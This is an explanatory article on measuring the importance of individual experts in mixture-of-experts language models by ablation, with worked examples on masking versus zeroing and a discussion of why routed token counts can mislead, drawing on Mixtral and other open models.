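# Measuring the importance of individual experts in mixture-of-experts language models by disabling them, and why routed token counts can mislead

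## What does an expert do, and what does its token count record?

A mixture-of-experts language model has layers that contain many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given piece of text. Developers can therefore enlarge the model without a matching rise in computation. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known example, Mixtral 8x7B. This open model from Mistral AI has 47 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 13 billion of them at each step.

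The saving does not extend to memory, because every expert has to be loaded whether or not the text needs it. In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed 57 gigabytes to load one mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 30 gigabytes after deleting half of its experts. Finding out which experts matter can therefore help reduce memory use, as well as help explain how such models work.

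The direct way to measure an expert's importance is ablation, which means switching the expert off, running the model again, and comparing the result with that of the intact model. Counting how many tokens, or pieces of text, each expert handles takes much less computation. The two methods can disagree because a token count records little of what an expert computes.

### From one feed-forward network to many

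Mixtral and its relatives are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector, which in Mixtral is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer updates the vector in two stages. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Each stage adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses this sum to predict the next token.

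Each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so the model can still run when a part is missing. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) relied on this in *Switch Transformers*. They capped the number of tokens an expert could take in one batch, and a token sent to a full expert skipped the computation and went on to the next layer unchanged. This typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

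A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention block and puts several feed-forward networks where there used to be one. In Mixtral there are eight per layer, each of them a complete feed-forward network of about 176 million parameters. A small learned component, the router, decides which of them a token visits:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector *x* by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
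2. It keeps the *k* highest scores and ignores the rest. This is top-*k* routing; in Mixtral *k* is 2.
3. A softmax turns the scores into positive gate weights: raise *e* to each score, then divide by the total.
4. Each selected expert processes *x*. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, with $E_i(x)$ for the output of expert *i* and $g_i(x)$ for its gate weight, the layer's output is

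$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Suppose a token's two highest scores are 2.0 for expert 3 and 1.0 for expert 6. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer adds $0.73\,E_3(x) + 0.27\,E_6(x)$ to the residual stream. The other six experts do nothing for this token. The next layer has its own router and its own eight experts, and its expert 3 is unrelated to this layer's expert 3.

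Models differ in step 3. Mixtral's two gate weights always sum to 1. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, the softmax runs over all 64 experts. The layer then uses the eight largest values without rescaling them, so they sum to less than 1. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula.

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choices. The layer adds their output to that of the routed experts. A shared expert's token count always equals the number of tokens in the text, so it can't be used to measure the expert's importance.

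In both Mixtral and OLMoE, an expert adds a vector to a running sum for each token it receives. That vector may be long or short, and it may or may not change the prediction. Despite their name, Mixtral's experts are not specialists in subjects such as law or chemistry. Jiang and colleagues found that its router distributed biology abstracts and philosophy papers among the experts in very similar ways. The patterns they did see looked more like syntax. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did the spaces that indent a line. Muennighoff and colleagues report clearer specialisation by subject and vocabulary in OLMoE, whose experts are smaller and more numerous.

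### Counting tokens

The routed token count of an expert is the number of tokens in a test text that the router sends to it. If a layer has eight experts and the router sends each token to two of them (top-2 routing), a text of 2,048 tokens produces 4,096 assignments, an average of 512 per expert.

Authors usually report the count as a share, either of the layer's assignments or of the tokens. If each token is assigned to two experts, an expert with 512 assignments may have 12.5% of the layer's assignments but have processed 25% of the tokens. Jiang and colleagues use the share of assignments and compare it with one eighth for each expert. The name of the measure also varies. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (Cui and Yao, 2024) uses "token throughput rate" and normalises the counts within each layer. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) uses "utilization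 rate", and Liu and colleagues use "Frequency".

Each time the router assigns a token to an expert, that expert's count rises by one. A token with a gate weight of 0.95 counts the same as one with a gate weight of 0.05, and the length of the expert's output vector does not affect the count. Liu and colleagues separate three ingredients of an expert's contribution to its layer. The count measures only one of them, how often the router selects the expert. The other two are how large its gate weights are and how strong its outputs are.

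### The pressure towards equal counts

Counts also depend on whether developers correct the router during training. Without correction, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model this way, every token in the first layer initially went to a single expert. A second expert later began to receive some, and the others remained what they call "dead weights", taking up memory without being used. Imbalance can also slow the model down, because developers often spread experts over several processors, and an overloaded processor holds up the rest.

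The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven routing that developers add to the quantity that training minimises. Cui and Yao, who trained Mixtral further on Chinese text to make a model called Chinese-Mixtral, write it for eight experts as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = 8 \sum_{i=0}^{7} f_i\, P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the training batch for which expert *i* has the highest score. $P_i$ is the router's probability for expert *i*, averaged over all tokens in the batch, including those sent to other experts. The sum runs over the experts in a layer. Multiplying it by the number of experts, 8, makes the value 1 when routing is perfectly even, since each of the eight products is then 1/8 × 1/8. The value is 4 if two experts split the tokens and the probability equally, and 8 if the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1. Cui and Yao multiply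 the result by 0.02 before adding it to the main training loss, so even routing adds 0.02 and sending everything to one expert adds 0.16.

Training relies on gradients, but $f_i$ provides none because a count changes in jumps. The correction therefore acts through $P_i$, as Fedus and colleagues explain in the paper that introduced this form of the loss. Because $f_i$ acts as a weight, the penalty pushes an expert's probability down harder the more tokens it already receives, so the pressure is always towards equal counts.

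But the penalty does not produce equal counts on every text. Fedus and colleagues designed the formula for models that send each token to a single expert. In a top-2 model, $f_i$ as Cui and Yao define it counts only first choices, and an expert that is seldom first may still often be second. The penalty also applies to training batches, which mix many kinds of text. Muennighoff and colleagues computed the same kind of loss for the finished OLMoE on separate sources. If $f_i$ counts all eight of a token's experts, even routing would give a value of 8. They measured 9.09 on general web text, 13.85 on code from GitHub and 14.48 on Wikipedia, so a routed token count depends on the text used to measure it.

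Newer models vary the method. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the Qwen3 models apply the penalty to the global batch, meaning all the text in one training step across all machines, to encourage specialisation. A single document can then rely heavily on a few experts without being penalised. Another approach, popularised by DeepSeek-V3, drops the penalty and instead adjusts a bias on each expert's score. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that its developers were tempted by this scheme, which did as well or slightly better in short trials, but kept the penalty because the main open-source software for running such models already supports that layout.

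### Loss and perplexity

Researchers measure the damage from an ablation by how much worse the model predicts the next token. The most common measure of prediction is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and smaller probabilities give larger losses. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 4 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

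Take a text of two tokens, and suppose that switching off an expert lowers the probability of each:

- Intact model: probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, losses 0.69 and 2.08, average 1.39, perplexity 4.
- One expert off: probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, losses 0.92 and 2.30, average 1.61, perplexity 5.

The expert's importance on this text is 0.22 nats, or one point of perplexity. A rise of 0.22 nats multiplies any model's perplexity by about 1.25, so the increase in points depends on the starting perplexity. It is one point for a model that starts at 4 and five points for a model that starts at 20.

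### The models

Most of the evidence on the importance of experts comes from five open models. The last column of the table gives the share of tokens that each routed expert would process if the router used all routed experts equally.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Experts per token (*k*) | Shared experts | Routed experts in total | Even share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
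| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | 256 | 25% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 1,024 | 12.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 60 | 4 | 4, built as one | 1,440 | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27, the first dense | 64 | 6 | 2 | 1,664 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 6,144 | 6.3% |

A dense layer has a single ordinary feed-forward network and no router, so DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 26 layers with experts to switch off.

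Qwen1.5-MoE can correctly be described as having either four shared experts or one, because the configuration in Hugging Face's *Qwen2MoE* documentation has a single shared block 5,632 units wide, four times the 1,408 units of a routed expert. The developer, Qwen, announced four shared experts in 2024, while Engmann and colleagues list one.

Mixtral differs from the other four models, which divide the work among many smaller experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) classes Mixtral as a conventional coarse-grained design and observes that a few large experts tend to learn the same common abilities. Current models follow no single pattern. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists Gemma-4-26B-A4B with 128 routed experts and one shared expert, and GPT-OSS-20B with 32 routed experts and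 no shared expert. Mixtral uses two experts per token in each layer, while OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B use eight, so a result from Mixtral may not hold for them.

### Why counts are tempting

Counts are attractive mostly because they take little compute to collect. The router chooses experts anyway, so logging its choices during one ordinary pass over a text gives a count for every expert in the model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is 6,144 counts, while ablating the same experts one at a time takes 6,144 further runs. Measuring only the change in a layer's output takes less compute than full ablation, but Liu and colleagues point out that it is still laborious, because for each expert you have to mask its score, select the top *k* again and recompute the gate weights.

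An expert with a count of zero on some text adds nothing to the residual stream there, and Muennighoff and colleagues note that one could remove an expert that a subject never uses without affecting performance on that subject. The formula for the layer's output does not imply the same for experts with low counts, because an expert that handles few tokens may still have a large effect on each of them. Some methods for pruning (deleting experts permanently to save memory) nevertheless rank experts by token count.

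## How is one expert switched off, and what is compared with the baseline?

The runs in an ablation study are identical except for the one expert that is off, so the experimenter can attribute any difference in the score to that expert. The procedure is:

1. Choose a model, a test text and a metric. The prompts, the numerical precision and the sampling settings also have to stay the same throughout.
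2. Run the intact model and record its score. This is the baseline.
3. Disable one expert in one layer.
4. Run the model on the same text again and record the new score.
5. Subtract one score from the other.
6. Restore the expert.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every other expert in every layer.

Without step 6, the tenth run would measure the loss of ten experts together.

If accuracy falls or perplexity rises when an expert is switched off, the expert was helping. It is convenient to define importance so that it is positive in these cases, as ablated minus baseline for loss or perplexity, and baseline minus ablated for accuracy. For example, if switching off an expert raises perplexity from 8.0 to 8.2 and lowers accuracy from 70% to 68.5%, its importance is 0.2 points of perplexity, or 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. A negative value means that the model did better without the expert.

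### Four ways to disable an expert

Step 3 hides a choice. There are at least four ways to disable an expert, and they can give quite different results.

The experimenter can mask the expert by setting its router score to a very low value before the router picks the top *k*. The next-ranked expert then takes its place, and the layer computes gate weights for the new set. Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026), in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, disabled groups of experts this way in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. They also tried a soft version that lowers the score by only 2 or 5. The router can still select an expert after this penalty, though it is less likely to, so the soft version doesn't test how the model behaves without the expert. Cui and Yao used masking in their study of Mixtral. Masking an expert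 completely has the same effect on the computation as deleting it, so this method measures what the model would lose without it.

Experimenters differ on how low to set the masked score. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) lower it only to the smallest score in the layer, arguing that in Qwen3-30B-A3B an extremely negative score would flatten the differences between the remaining gate weights. This looks mistaken, because the ratio between two experts' gate weights depends only on those two experts' scores, and Qwen3 rescales the selected weights to sum to 1. Either value keeps the expert out of the top eight, so the results should be the same.

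Another method is zeroing, in which the router chooses experts as usual but the experimenter replaces one expert's output with zeros. No other expert is substituted and the other gate weights don't change, so the layer adds less to the residual stream. Engmann and colleagues disable experts this way. Zeroing measures what the expert's vector contributes while everything else in the layer stays fixed.

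The experimenter can also zero the expert and scale up the gate weights of the token's remaining experts so that they sum to 1. This measures how well the router's other selected experts compensate for the missing one when no replacement is added.

Finally, the experimenter can replace the expert's output with its average. *MoNE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaces an expert with a "novice", a vector that is the same for every token. This vector is the average of the expert's outputs over the calibration tokens that the router sent to it. The router still selects the expert, and the gate weight still multiplies the vector.

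Zhang and colleagues designed novices to save memory, but substituting one for an expert also tests how much the model depends on that expert's response to each particular token. An expert that adds nearly the same vector for every token could look important when zeroed and unimportant when replaced by its average output, because the model would need the vector but not the computation that produces it.

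### A worked example

Take one token and a layer with three experts, where the router sends each token to two of them. The router's probabilities are 0.5 for expert A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, so it selects A and B. Dividing by their sum, 0.8, gives gate weights of 0.625 and 0.375. To keep the arithmetic short, let the vectors have two numbers instead of thousands. A's output is (2, 0) and B's is (0, 1). C's output would be (1.8, 0.2), which is close to A's. The intact layer's output is

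$$0.625\,(2, 0) + 0.375\,(0, 1) = (1.25,\ 0.375)$$

The table shows the output when A is switched off using each of three methods, and how far that output is from the intact one. The last column gives the distance when B is switched off instead.

| Method | Gate weights with A off | Output with A off | Distance with A off | Distance with B off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, C steps in | B 0.6, C 0.4 | (0.72, 0.68) | 0.61 | 0.76 |
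| Zeroing | B 0.375 | (0, 0.375) | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| Zeroing and rescaling | B 1 | (0, 1) | 1.40 | 0.84 |

With A off, masking moves the output least, because C supplies almost the same vector as A did. Rescaling moves it most, because it enlarges B's output, which points in another direction and so adds to the error. The effect of substituting A's average output depends on that average. If the average were (1.5, 0.5), the layer's output would be (0.94, 0.69), and its distance from the baseline would be 0.44.

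The choice of method can also reverse the ranking of the experts. A matters more than three times as much as B under zeroing, but B matters more under masking, because C can replace A and no expert in the layer resembles B. Both rankings are correct, since zeroing measures what each expert contributes, while masking measures how much the layer's output changes when other experts can replace it.

### The rerouting term

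Liu and colleagues derive a general formula for the difference between masking and zeroing. Let *j* be the expert that the experimenter masks and *r* the expert that replaces it. Write $g_i$ for the gate weights before masking and $g_i'$ for those after it. The intact output is the contribution of *j* plus those of the other selected experts:

$$y = g_j E_j + \sum_{i \neq j} g_i E_i$$

After masking, the other experts have new gate weights and the replacement joins them:

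$$y' = \sum_{i \neq j} g_i' E_i + g_r' E_r$$

In both formulas the sum runs over the experts that the router had selected along with *j*. Subtracting gives

$$y - y' = \underbrace{g_j E_j}_{\text{removed contribution}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq j} (g_i - g_i')\, E_i - g_r' E_r}_{\text{rerouting term}}$$

In the example, the removed contribution is 0.625 × (2, 0) = (1.25, 0). The rerouting term is (0.375 − 0.6) × (0, 1) − 0.4 × (1.8, 0.2) = (−0.72, −0.305). Their sum is (0.53, −0.305), which has length 0.61. With zeroing alone, the difference from the baseline is only the removed contribution. Zeroing and rescaling also changes the other experts' gate weights but adds no replacement expert.

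Liu and colleagues ranked the experts in each layer of four models with and without the rerouting term, using about half a million tokens of web text. They then compared which experts would be deleted under each ranking if the lowest quarter or the lowest half were removed. The two selections usually overlapped by about 95%, and the lowest overlap was a little over 85%, for Qwen3-30B-A3B with a quarter removed. Reversals like the one between A and B therefore seem to be uncommon when the displacement is added up over many tokens. However, the comparison only covers which experts fall in the bottom group, so the order of the most important experts could still change.

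Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, give a shorter formula for zeroing and rescaling. If the gate weights sum to 1, removing expert *j* moves the layer's output by

$$\frac{g_j}{1 - g_j}\, \lVert E_j - y \rVert$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. For expert A this is 0.625/0.375 × 0.84 = 1.40, as in the table. The formula implies that an expert whose output equals the layer's combined output can go without any effect on the layer, however large its gate weight.

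Gate weights and output lengths are therefore not enough to tell which expert can be removed with the least harm. Song and Zheng prove this with three equally weighted experts whose outputs are single numbers. If the outputs are 8, 3 and 10, removing the first expert changes the average least, from 7 to 6.5. Changing the third output to −10 leaves all the lengths the same, but removing the second expert now changes the average least.

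Song and Zheng also derive a formula that includes the replacement expert. Whichever selected expert is disabled, the same next-ranked expert replaces it for that token. Calculating the displacement for all of the token's selected experts therefore requires only one extra expert output per token, not a separate run for each expert.

### Using the wrong rule for gate weights

Models use different rules for gate weights, and an ablation program has to use the same rule as the model it tests. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE use the router's probabilities without rescaling them, while Qwen3, Mixtral and IBM's Granite models rescale them to sum to 1. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of using the wrong rule.

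Suppose the probabilities of a token's eight experts in OLMoE sum to 0.4. Rescaling them to 1 multiplies the experts' combined output by 2.5, while the residual stream it is added to stays the same size. The experts' output is then much too large relative to the residual stream, and the same error occurs in every layer where the program rescales.

The clearest evidence comes from runs in which Cheng and colleagues disabled no experts but changed the number that OLMoE uses per token, which is normally 8. With 16 experts, perplexity was 10.75 under the model's own rule, close to the unchanged model's 10.89, but 88.76 with rescaled weights. With four experts, it was 15.28 under the model's own rule and 27,852 with rescaling. Fewer experts have a smaller total probability, so rescaling multiplies their output by more.

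The rule also matters when experts are missing. Cheng and colleagues disabled half of the experts in every layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which raised perplexity from 9.00 to 17.21 under zeroing. Disabling the same experts and rescaling the remaining weights raised it to 258,622. Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose own rule is to rescale, showed the opposite pattern. With half of its experts off, its perplexity was 11.54 with rescaling. Masking gave 10.90 with the model's own rule and 111.84 with raw probabilities.

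Disabling a single expert in one layer would do far less damage than this. But the differences between single experts are also small, and an error in the gate weights could easily be larger than the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

Masking and zeroing give different results even when the experimenter follows the model's own rule. With half of the experts off, masking did more damage than zeroing in DeepSeek-V2-Lite (45.20 against 17.21) but less in OLMoE (232.77 against 798.58), so neither method is generally milder. Comparing the importance of experts in two models is therefore risky if one experimenter used masking and the other zeroing.

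### What to compare with the baseline

After disabling the expert, the experimenter can take a reading at the layer itself, at one predicted token, or over a whole test.

The measure taken at the layer is displacement, which is the distance between the layer's outputs with and without the expert. Engmann and colleagues call it the "gap norm", and the worked example used it. It does not involve the later layers, so it can't show whether the change affects the model's prediction.

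Normalisation is one reason a large displacement may have little effect. *FN-Prune* (Li and Xu, 2026) studied models that divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before the next block uses it. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0). Removing a contribution of (2, 0) leaves (8, 0), which normalises to the same vector as (10, 0). Removing a contribution of (0, 2) leaves (10, −2), which points in a new direction, and normalisation preserves that difference. The two contributions are equally long, but only the second removal changes what the next block receives. Shrinking the residual stream to (8, 0) can still have an effect further on, because whatever later layers add to it will be relatively larger.

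Engmann and colleagues measure an expert's importance by zeroing it at a single position in the text and recording the change in the loss for the next token. This shows whether zeroing the expert affects that prediction, but it does not include any effect on later tokens, although attention can carry a change forward to them.

A score over a whole test comes closest to what users of a model care about, but it combines many tokens, so a severe effect on a few of them can disappear in the average. The result also depends heavily on the choice of test. When Cheng and colleagues zeroed half of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ fell only from 83.1% to 78.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it fell from 58.5% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. On GSM8K, which requires written solutions to school mathematics problems, it fell from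 66.2% to 0.4%.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when an answer changes from right to wrong or back. Disabling an expert may lower the probability of every correct answer without changing any of the model's answers. Once a model is guessing, further damage barely changes its accuracy.

Small differences in accuracy may be noise. Bandarkar and colleagues estimate that their results varied by 1–2% between runs because of slight changes in the prompts or randomness in generating the answers. When they switched off random sets of up to 25 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4.4% of the correct answers became wrong and 3.2% of the wrong answers became right. Switching off a single expert would presumably change fewer answers, so its effect could be hard to tell from chance.

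Comparing the two runs question by question reveals changes that cancel out in the total score. Cheng and colleagues compared zeroing with masking this way in OLMoE, with a quarter of the experts disabled. On MMLU, the model answered 360 questions correctly only under zeroing and 215 only under masking. The net difference is 145 questions, but the choice of method changed the result on 575. They used McNemar's test, which compares the counts of 360 and 215, to show that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

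### Checking the code

A faulty ablation program still produces numbers, so it is worth testing the program first. Engmann and colleagues ran four checks on each of their three models:

- **The baseline is right.** The average loss per token has to match the loss that Hugging Face's standard software reports for the same text. They allowed a difference of 0.01 at half precision and 0.0001 at full precision.
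- **The expert comes back.** They measured the loss at one position before, during and after an ablation. The values before and after have to agree to within 0.001. A larger gap would mean that part of the ablation was still active in later runs.
- **Positions differ.** Among 100 positions in a text, more than half have to have distinct losses. A program that returned the same value everywhere would fail.
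- **The ablation acts in the right place.** Disabling an expert has to change the loss more at a position where the router selected it than at one where it did not.

All three models passed the checks. Engmann and colleagues ran them at each of the five layers they tested in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and at one middle layer each in OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE.

To check that masking worked, Sharma and colleagues also counted how often the router still selected a masked expert. They required the total to be zero before drawing any conclusions.

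All of these checks could miss an error in the gate weights that occurs only while an expert is off. Cheng and colleagues ran their ablation code with an empty list of disabled experts and confirmed that it reproduced the intact model. This test would catch code that wrongly rescales the gate weights of every token, but not code that does so only for tokens that have lost an expert. The experimenter therefore also has to inspect the gate weights of a few affected tokens.

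### The cost

Excluding the baseline, testing each expert once takes 256 runs for Mixtral and 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Fine-grained models, which have many small experts, therefore take much more work to test fully, even though each run may need less computation.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression*, measured the computing time needed to ablate every expert. It took 20 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 22 for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and 130 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is about 76 seconds per expert for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is manageable for one map, but each further text, task or method of disabling adds to the time.

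Disabling an expert in layer 30 has no effect on layers 1 to 29, so when the text is fixed, the experimenter can store those layers' outputs and rerun only the rest of the model. Averaged over all layers, this saves about half of the computation. It helps less when the model writes its own answers, because once one word changes, the rest of the text may change too.

Another option is to use less text. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison that used only ten samples per expert, because the exact calculation requires rerunning the later part of the network once for every expert. Ten samples may be too few for an expert that the router seldom selects.

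### Estimating the effect from gradients

Ding and colleagues estimate each expert's effect from gradients, which avoids separate ablation runs. This took 1.4 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 5.2 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1/14 and 1/25 of the GPU time ablation needed.

The estimate starts from zeroing. If the layer's output is $y = \sum_i g_i E_i$, zeroing expert *j* changes it by $-g_j E_j$. For a small change in *y*, the loss *L* changes by approximately its gradient with respect to *y* times that change:

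$$\Delta L_j \approx -\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \cdot (g_j E_j)$$

The gradient consists of one slope for each number in *y*, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Since $E_j$ enters *y* multiplied by $g_j$, the gradient with respect to $E_j$ is $g_j$ times the gradient with respect to *y*. The formula therefore simplifies to

$$\Delta L_j \approx -\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_j} \cdot E_j$$

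Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in training, gives $\partial L / \partial E_j$ for every expert in a layer in one backward pass.

If the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output in the worked example is (−0.4, 0.1), we can estimate the effect of zeroing each expert. A contributes (1.25, 0), so the estimated effect of zeroing it is 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 nats. B contributes (0, 0.375), so the estimated effect of zeroing it is −0.1 × 0.375, or about −0.04 nats. By this estimate, the model would do slightly better on this token without B.

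The formula should fail in several situations. One is masking, because the formula has no rerouting term and so approximates only zeroing. In the example, masking A changes the output by (−0.53, 0.305). With the same gradient, the loss would rise by about 0.24 nats, less than half the estimate for zeroing.

The estimate should also be poor for experts with large outputs, because a gradient describes only small changes. Li and Xu give formulas for the exact change in the normalised residual stream when an expert is removed, and for the gradient-based approximation of that change. If the residual stream is (3, 4) and the expert's contribution to it is (3, 0), their formulas give an exact change of length 0.89 and an approximation of 0.68. The error shrinks as the contribution becomes smaller relative to the residual stream.

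The estimate can also fail where the loss is flat. Ding and colleagues evaluate the loss against the layer's original output. If this loss measures the distance from that output, it is at its minimum when the model is intact, so the gradient is zero and so is the estimate for every expert. Ding and colleagues scale all the expert outputs in the layer by a small factor when they collect their estimates, probably to move away from this point.

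The ordinary next-token loss has a similar problem. Suppose we multiply all of an expert's outputs by a factor *s*, so that the expert is intact at *s* = 1 and off at *s* = 0. Ablation compares the loss at these two settings, while the gradient formula, summed over all tokens, uses only the slope of the loss at *s* = 1.

Scaling an expert's output is equivalent to scaling its last weight matrix, which training has already adjusted to reduce the loss. In a fully trained model, on text like its training data, the slope of the loss with respect to this scale should therefore be close to zero for every expert, even one whose removal would do great damage. The estimates for single tokens can be nonzero, but they would largely cancel out when summed.

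## What did switching off every expert in Mixtral show?

The doubt about token counts began with a March 2024 paper by Cui and Yao on adapting Mixtral to Chinese. A short section near the end has four coloured grids. Two are importance maps, with one cell for each expert in each layer, coloured by the effect of disabling that expert. The other two show how many tokens each expert processed. The expert whose removal did the most damage was not the one that processed the most tokens in its layer.

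### The model and the experiment

Cui and Yao made Chinese-Mixtral by training the original Mixtral 8x7B on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, or about 7 billion tokens. They used QLoRA, a method that freezes most of the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. Chinese-Mixtral has the same architecture as Mixtral, but some of these matrices modify the router, so it may send a token to different experts.

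They measured the effect of each expert by perplexity on a small held-out set of text and by accuracy on C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions from *C-EVAL* by Huang, Bai and colleagues. The questions cover 52 subjects, ranging from middle-school history to professional exams for accountants and physicians. Each has four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. With five worked examples in the prompt, Chinese-Mixtral scored 54.2% on C-Eval's validation questions, about the same as the original Mixtral's 54.6%.

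Cui and Yao disabled experts by masking, so each cell shows what the model lost after the next-ranked expert had stepped in. Its value is

$$\text{cell} = \text{score with the expert disabled} - \text{baseline score}$$

Each map needs 257 runs, including the baseline. If the C-Eval map used the 1,346 validation questions, the model answered about 346,000 questions in total.

The technique came from earlier work on attention. In *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied models that answer questions about a passage. They divided attention into four zones, such as attention from the passage to the question, and disabled one zone in one layer at a time. They then coloured a grid by how much the number of exactly correct answers changed.

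That study had already found that an easily collected internal quantity can be a poor guide to importance. Tokens often attend strongly to themselves, but when Cui and colleagues trained a model without this attention to self, its score on a Chinese test rose by 0.75 points. They averaged their test scores over five training runs and calculated the correlation between the size of an attention score and its effect on performance. Cui and Yao don't report repeated runs or a correlation for their experts.

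### Reading the maps

The formula subtracts the baseline in both maps, but high accuracy is good and high perplexity is bad. The same colour therefore has opposite meanings:

| Map | Blue cell | Red cell |
|---|---|---|
| C-Eval accuracy | Accuracy fell, so the expert was helping | Accuracy rose, so the model did better without the expert |
| Perplexity | Perplexity fell, so the model did better without the expert | Perplexity rose, so the expert was helping |

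A pale cell means that disabling the expert changed little. This could be because the expert contributes little or because its replacement has the same effect, and masking cannot distinguish between the two.

Cui and Yao number the experts in each layer from 0 to 7, and apparently number the layers from 0 too, so "expert 3 in layer 1" would be the fourth expert in the second layer.

A map also depends on how well the intact model does on the test. Chinese-Mixtral scored 0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because its answers lacked the four hash signs that the scoring program looks for. A map based on GSM8K could not have contained any blue cells, since removing an expert cannot lower accuracy below zero.

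### Which layers mattered

Removing experts from the lower layers, those nearest the input, had a large effect on both measures. This may be partly because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, but Cui and Yao did not test this.

The perplexity and C-Eval maps differ further up the model. Disabling experts in the middle layers affected perplexity least, while disabling some in the upper layers, such as expert 0 in layer 29, had a large effect. On C-Eval, disabling some upper-layer experts improved accuracy. Cui and Yao give expert 7 in layer 27 as an example.

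No removal visibly lowered perplexity, although a very small drop could be too pale to see. If most experts had no effect on the held-out text, small random differences should have lowered perplexity in many of the 256 cells. The lack of visible drops therefore suggests that nearly all of the experts helped at least slightly. This is expected if the held-out text resembles the training text, because training adjusts every expert to predict such text better.

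Expert 7 in layer 27 therefore seems to hinder the model on exam questions but not on ordinary text. This is possible because C-Eval scores only the chosen option, and an expert that usually improves predictions may still lead the model to the wrong option on some close questions. But the rise in accuracy could also be noise.

Cui and Yao repeated the experiment on Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct, a version they had trained further on 5 million instructions, and report that the maps looked similar. This makes it less likely that the broad pattern is specific to one set of weights. It is weaker evidence for the results in individual cells, because they do not say whether the same upper-layer experts stood out.

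### The most important expert was not the busiest

Expert 3 in layer 1 was the most important expert on both maps. Cui and Yao also counted the tokens each expert processed on C-Eval and on the held-out text. On both, at least one other expert in layer 1 processed more tokens than expert 3. They concluded that the number of processed tokens "might not be a direct indicator" of importance.

This is a counterexample to ranking experts by token count. Anyone who used the counts to pick the expert in layer 1 whose removal would hurt the model most would have picked the wrong one on both texts.

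One counterexample does not show that token counts are useless, because they can be a fairly good guide to the importance of most experts in a layer and still miss the most important one. Cui and Yao did not calculate how well the counts predict importance across the other experts. If expert 3 ranked first of eight in importance but fifth in token count, and the counts put the other seven in the right order, the rank correlation would still be 0.76, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If expert 3 instead had the lowest count, the correlation would be 0.33.

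Cui and Yao also do not call expert 3 rarely used. Its cells are paler than others in layer 1, but Cui and Yao give no figures. Some evidence from the original Mixtral suggests that it is used fairly often. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture Compressor for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Gains More*, observed that expert 3 in layer 1 had low gate weights but a comparatively high token count. They do not say whether their numbering starts at 0 or 1, so this may be a different expert. They also used English text and the original weights, which could change the counts.

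Most of Mixtral's experts receive similar numbers of tokens. *Fiddler* (2024), a paper on running mixture-of-experts models with limited graphics memory, reports token counts for all 256 experts on a sample of chatbot conversations, as fractions of the busiest expert's count. The average is 0.71, and half of the experts lie between 0.67 and 0.76.

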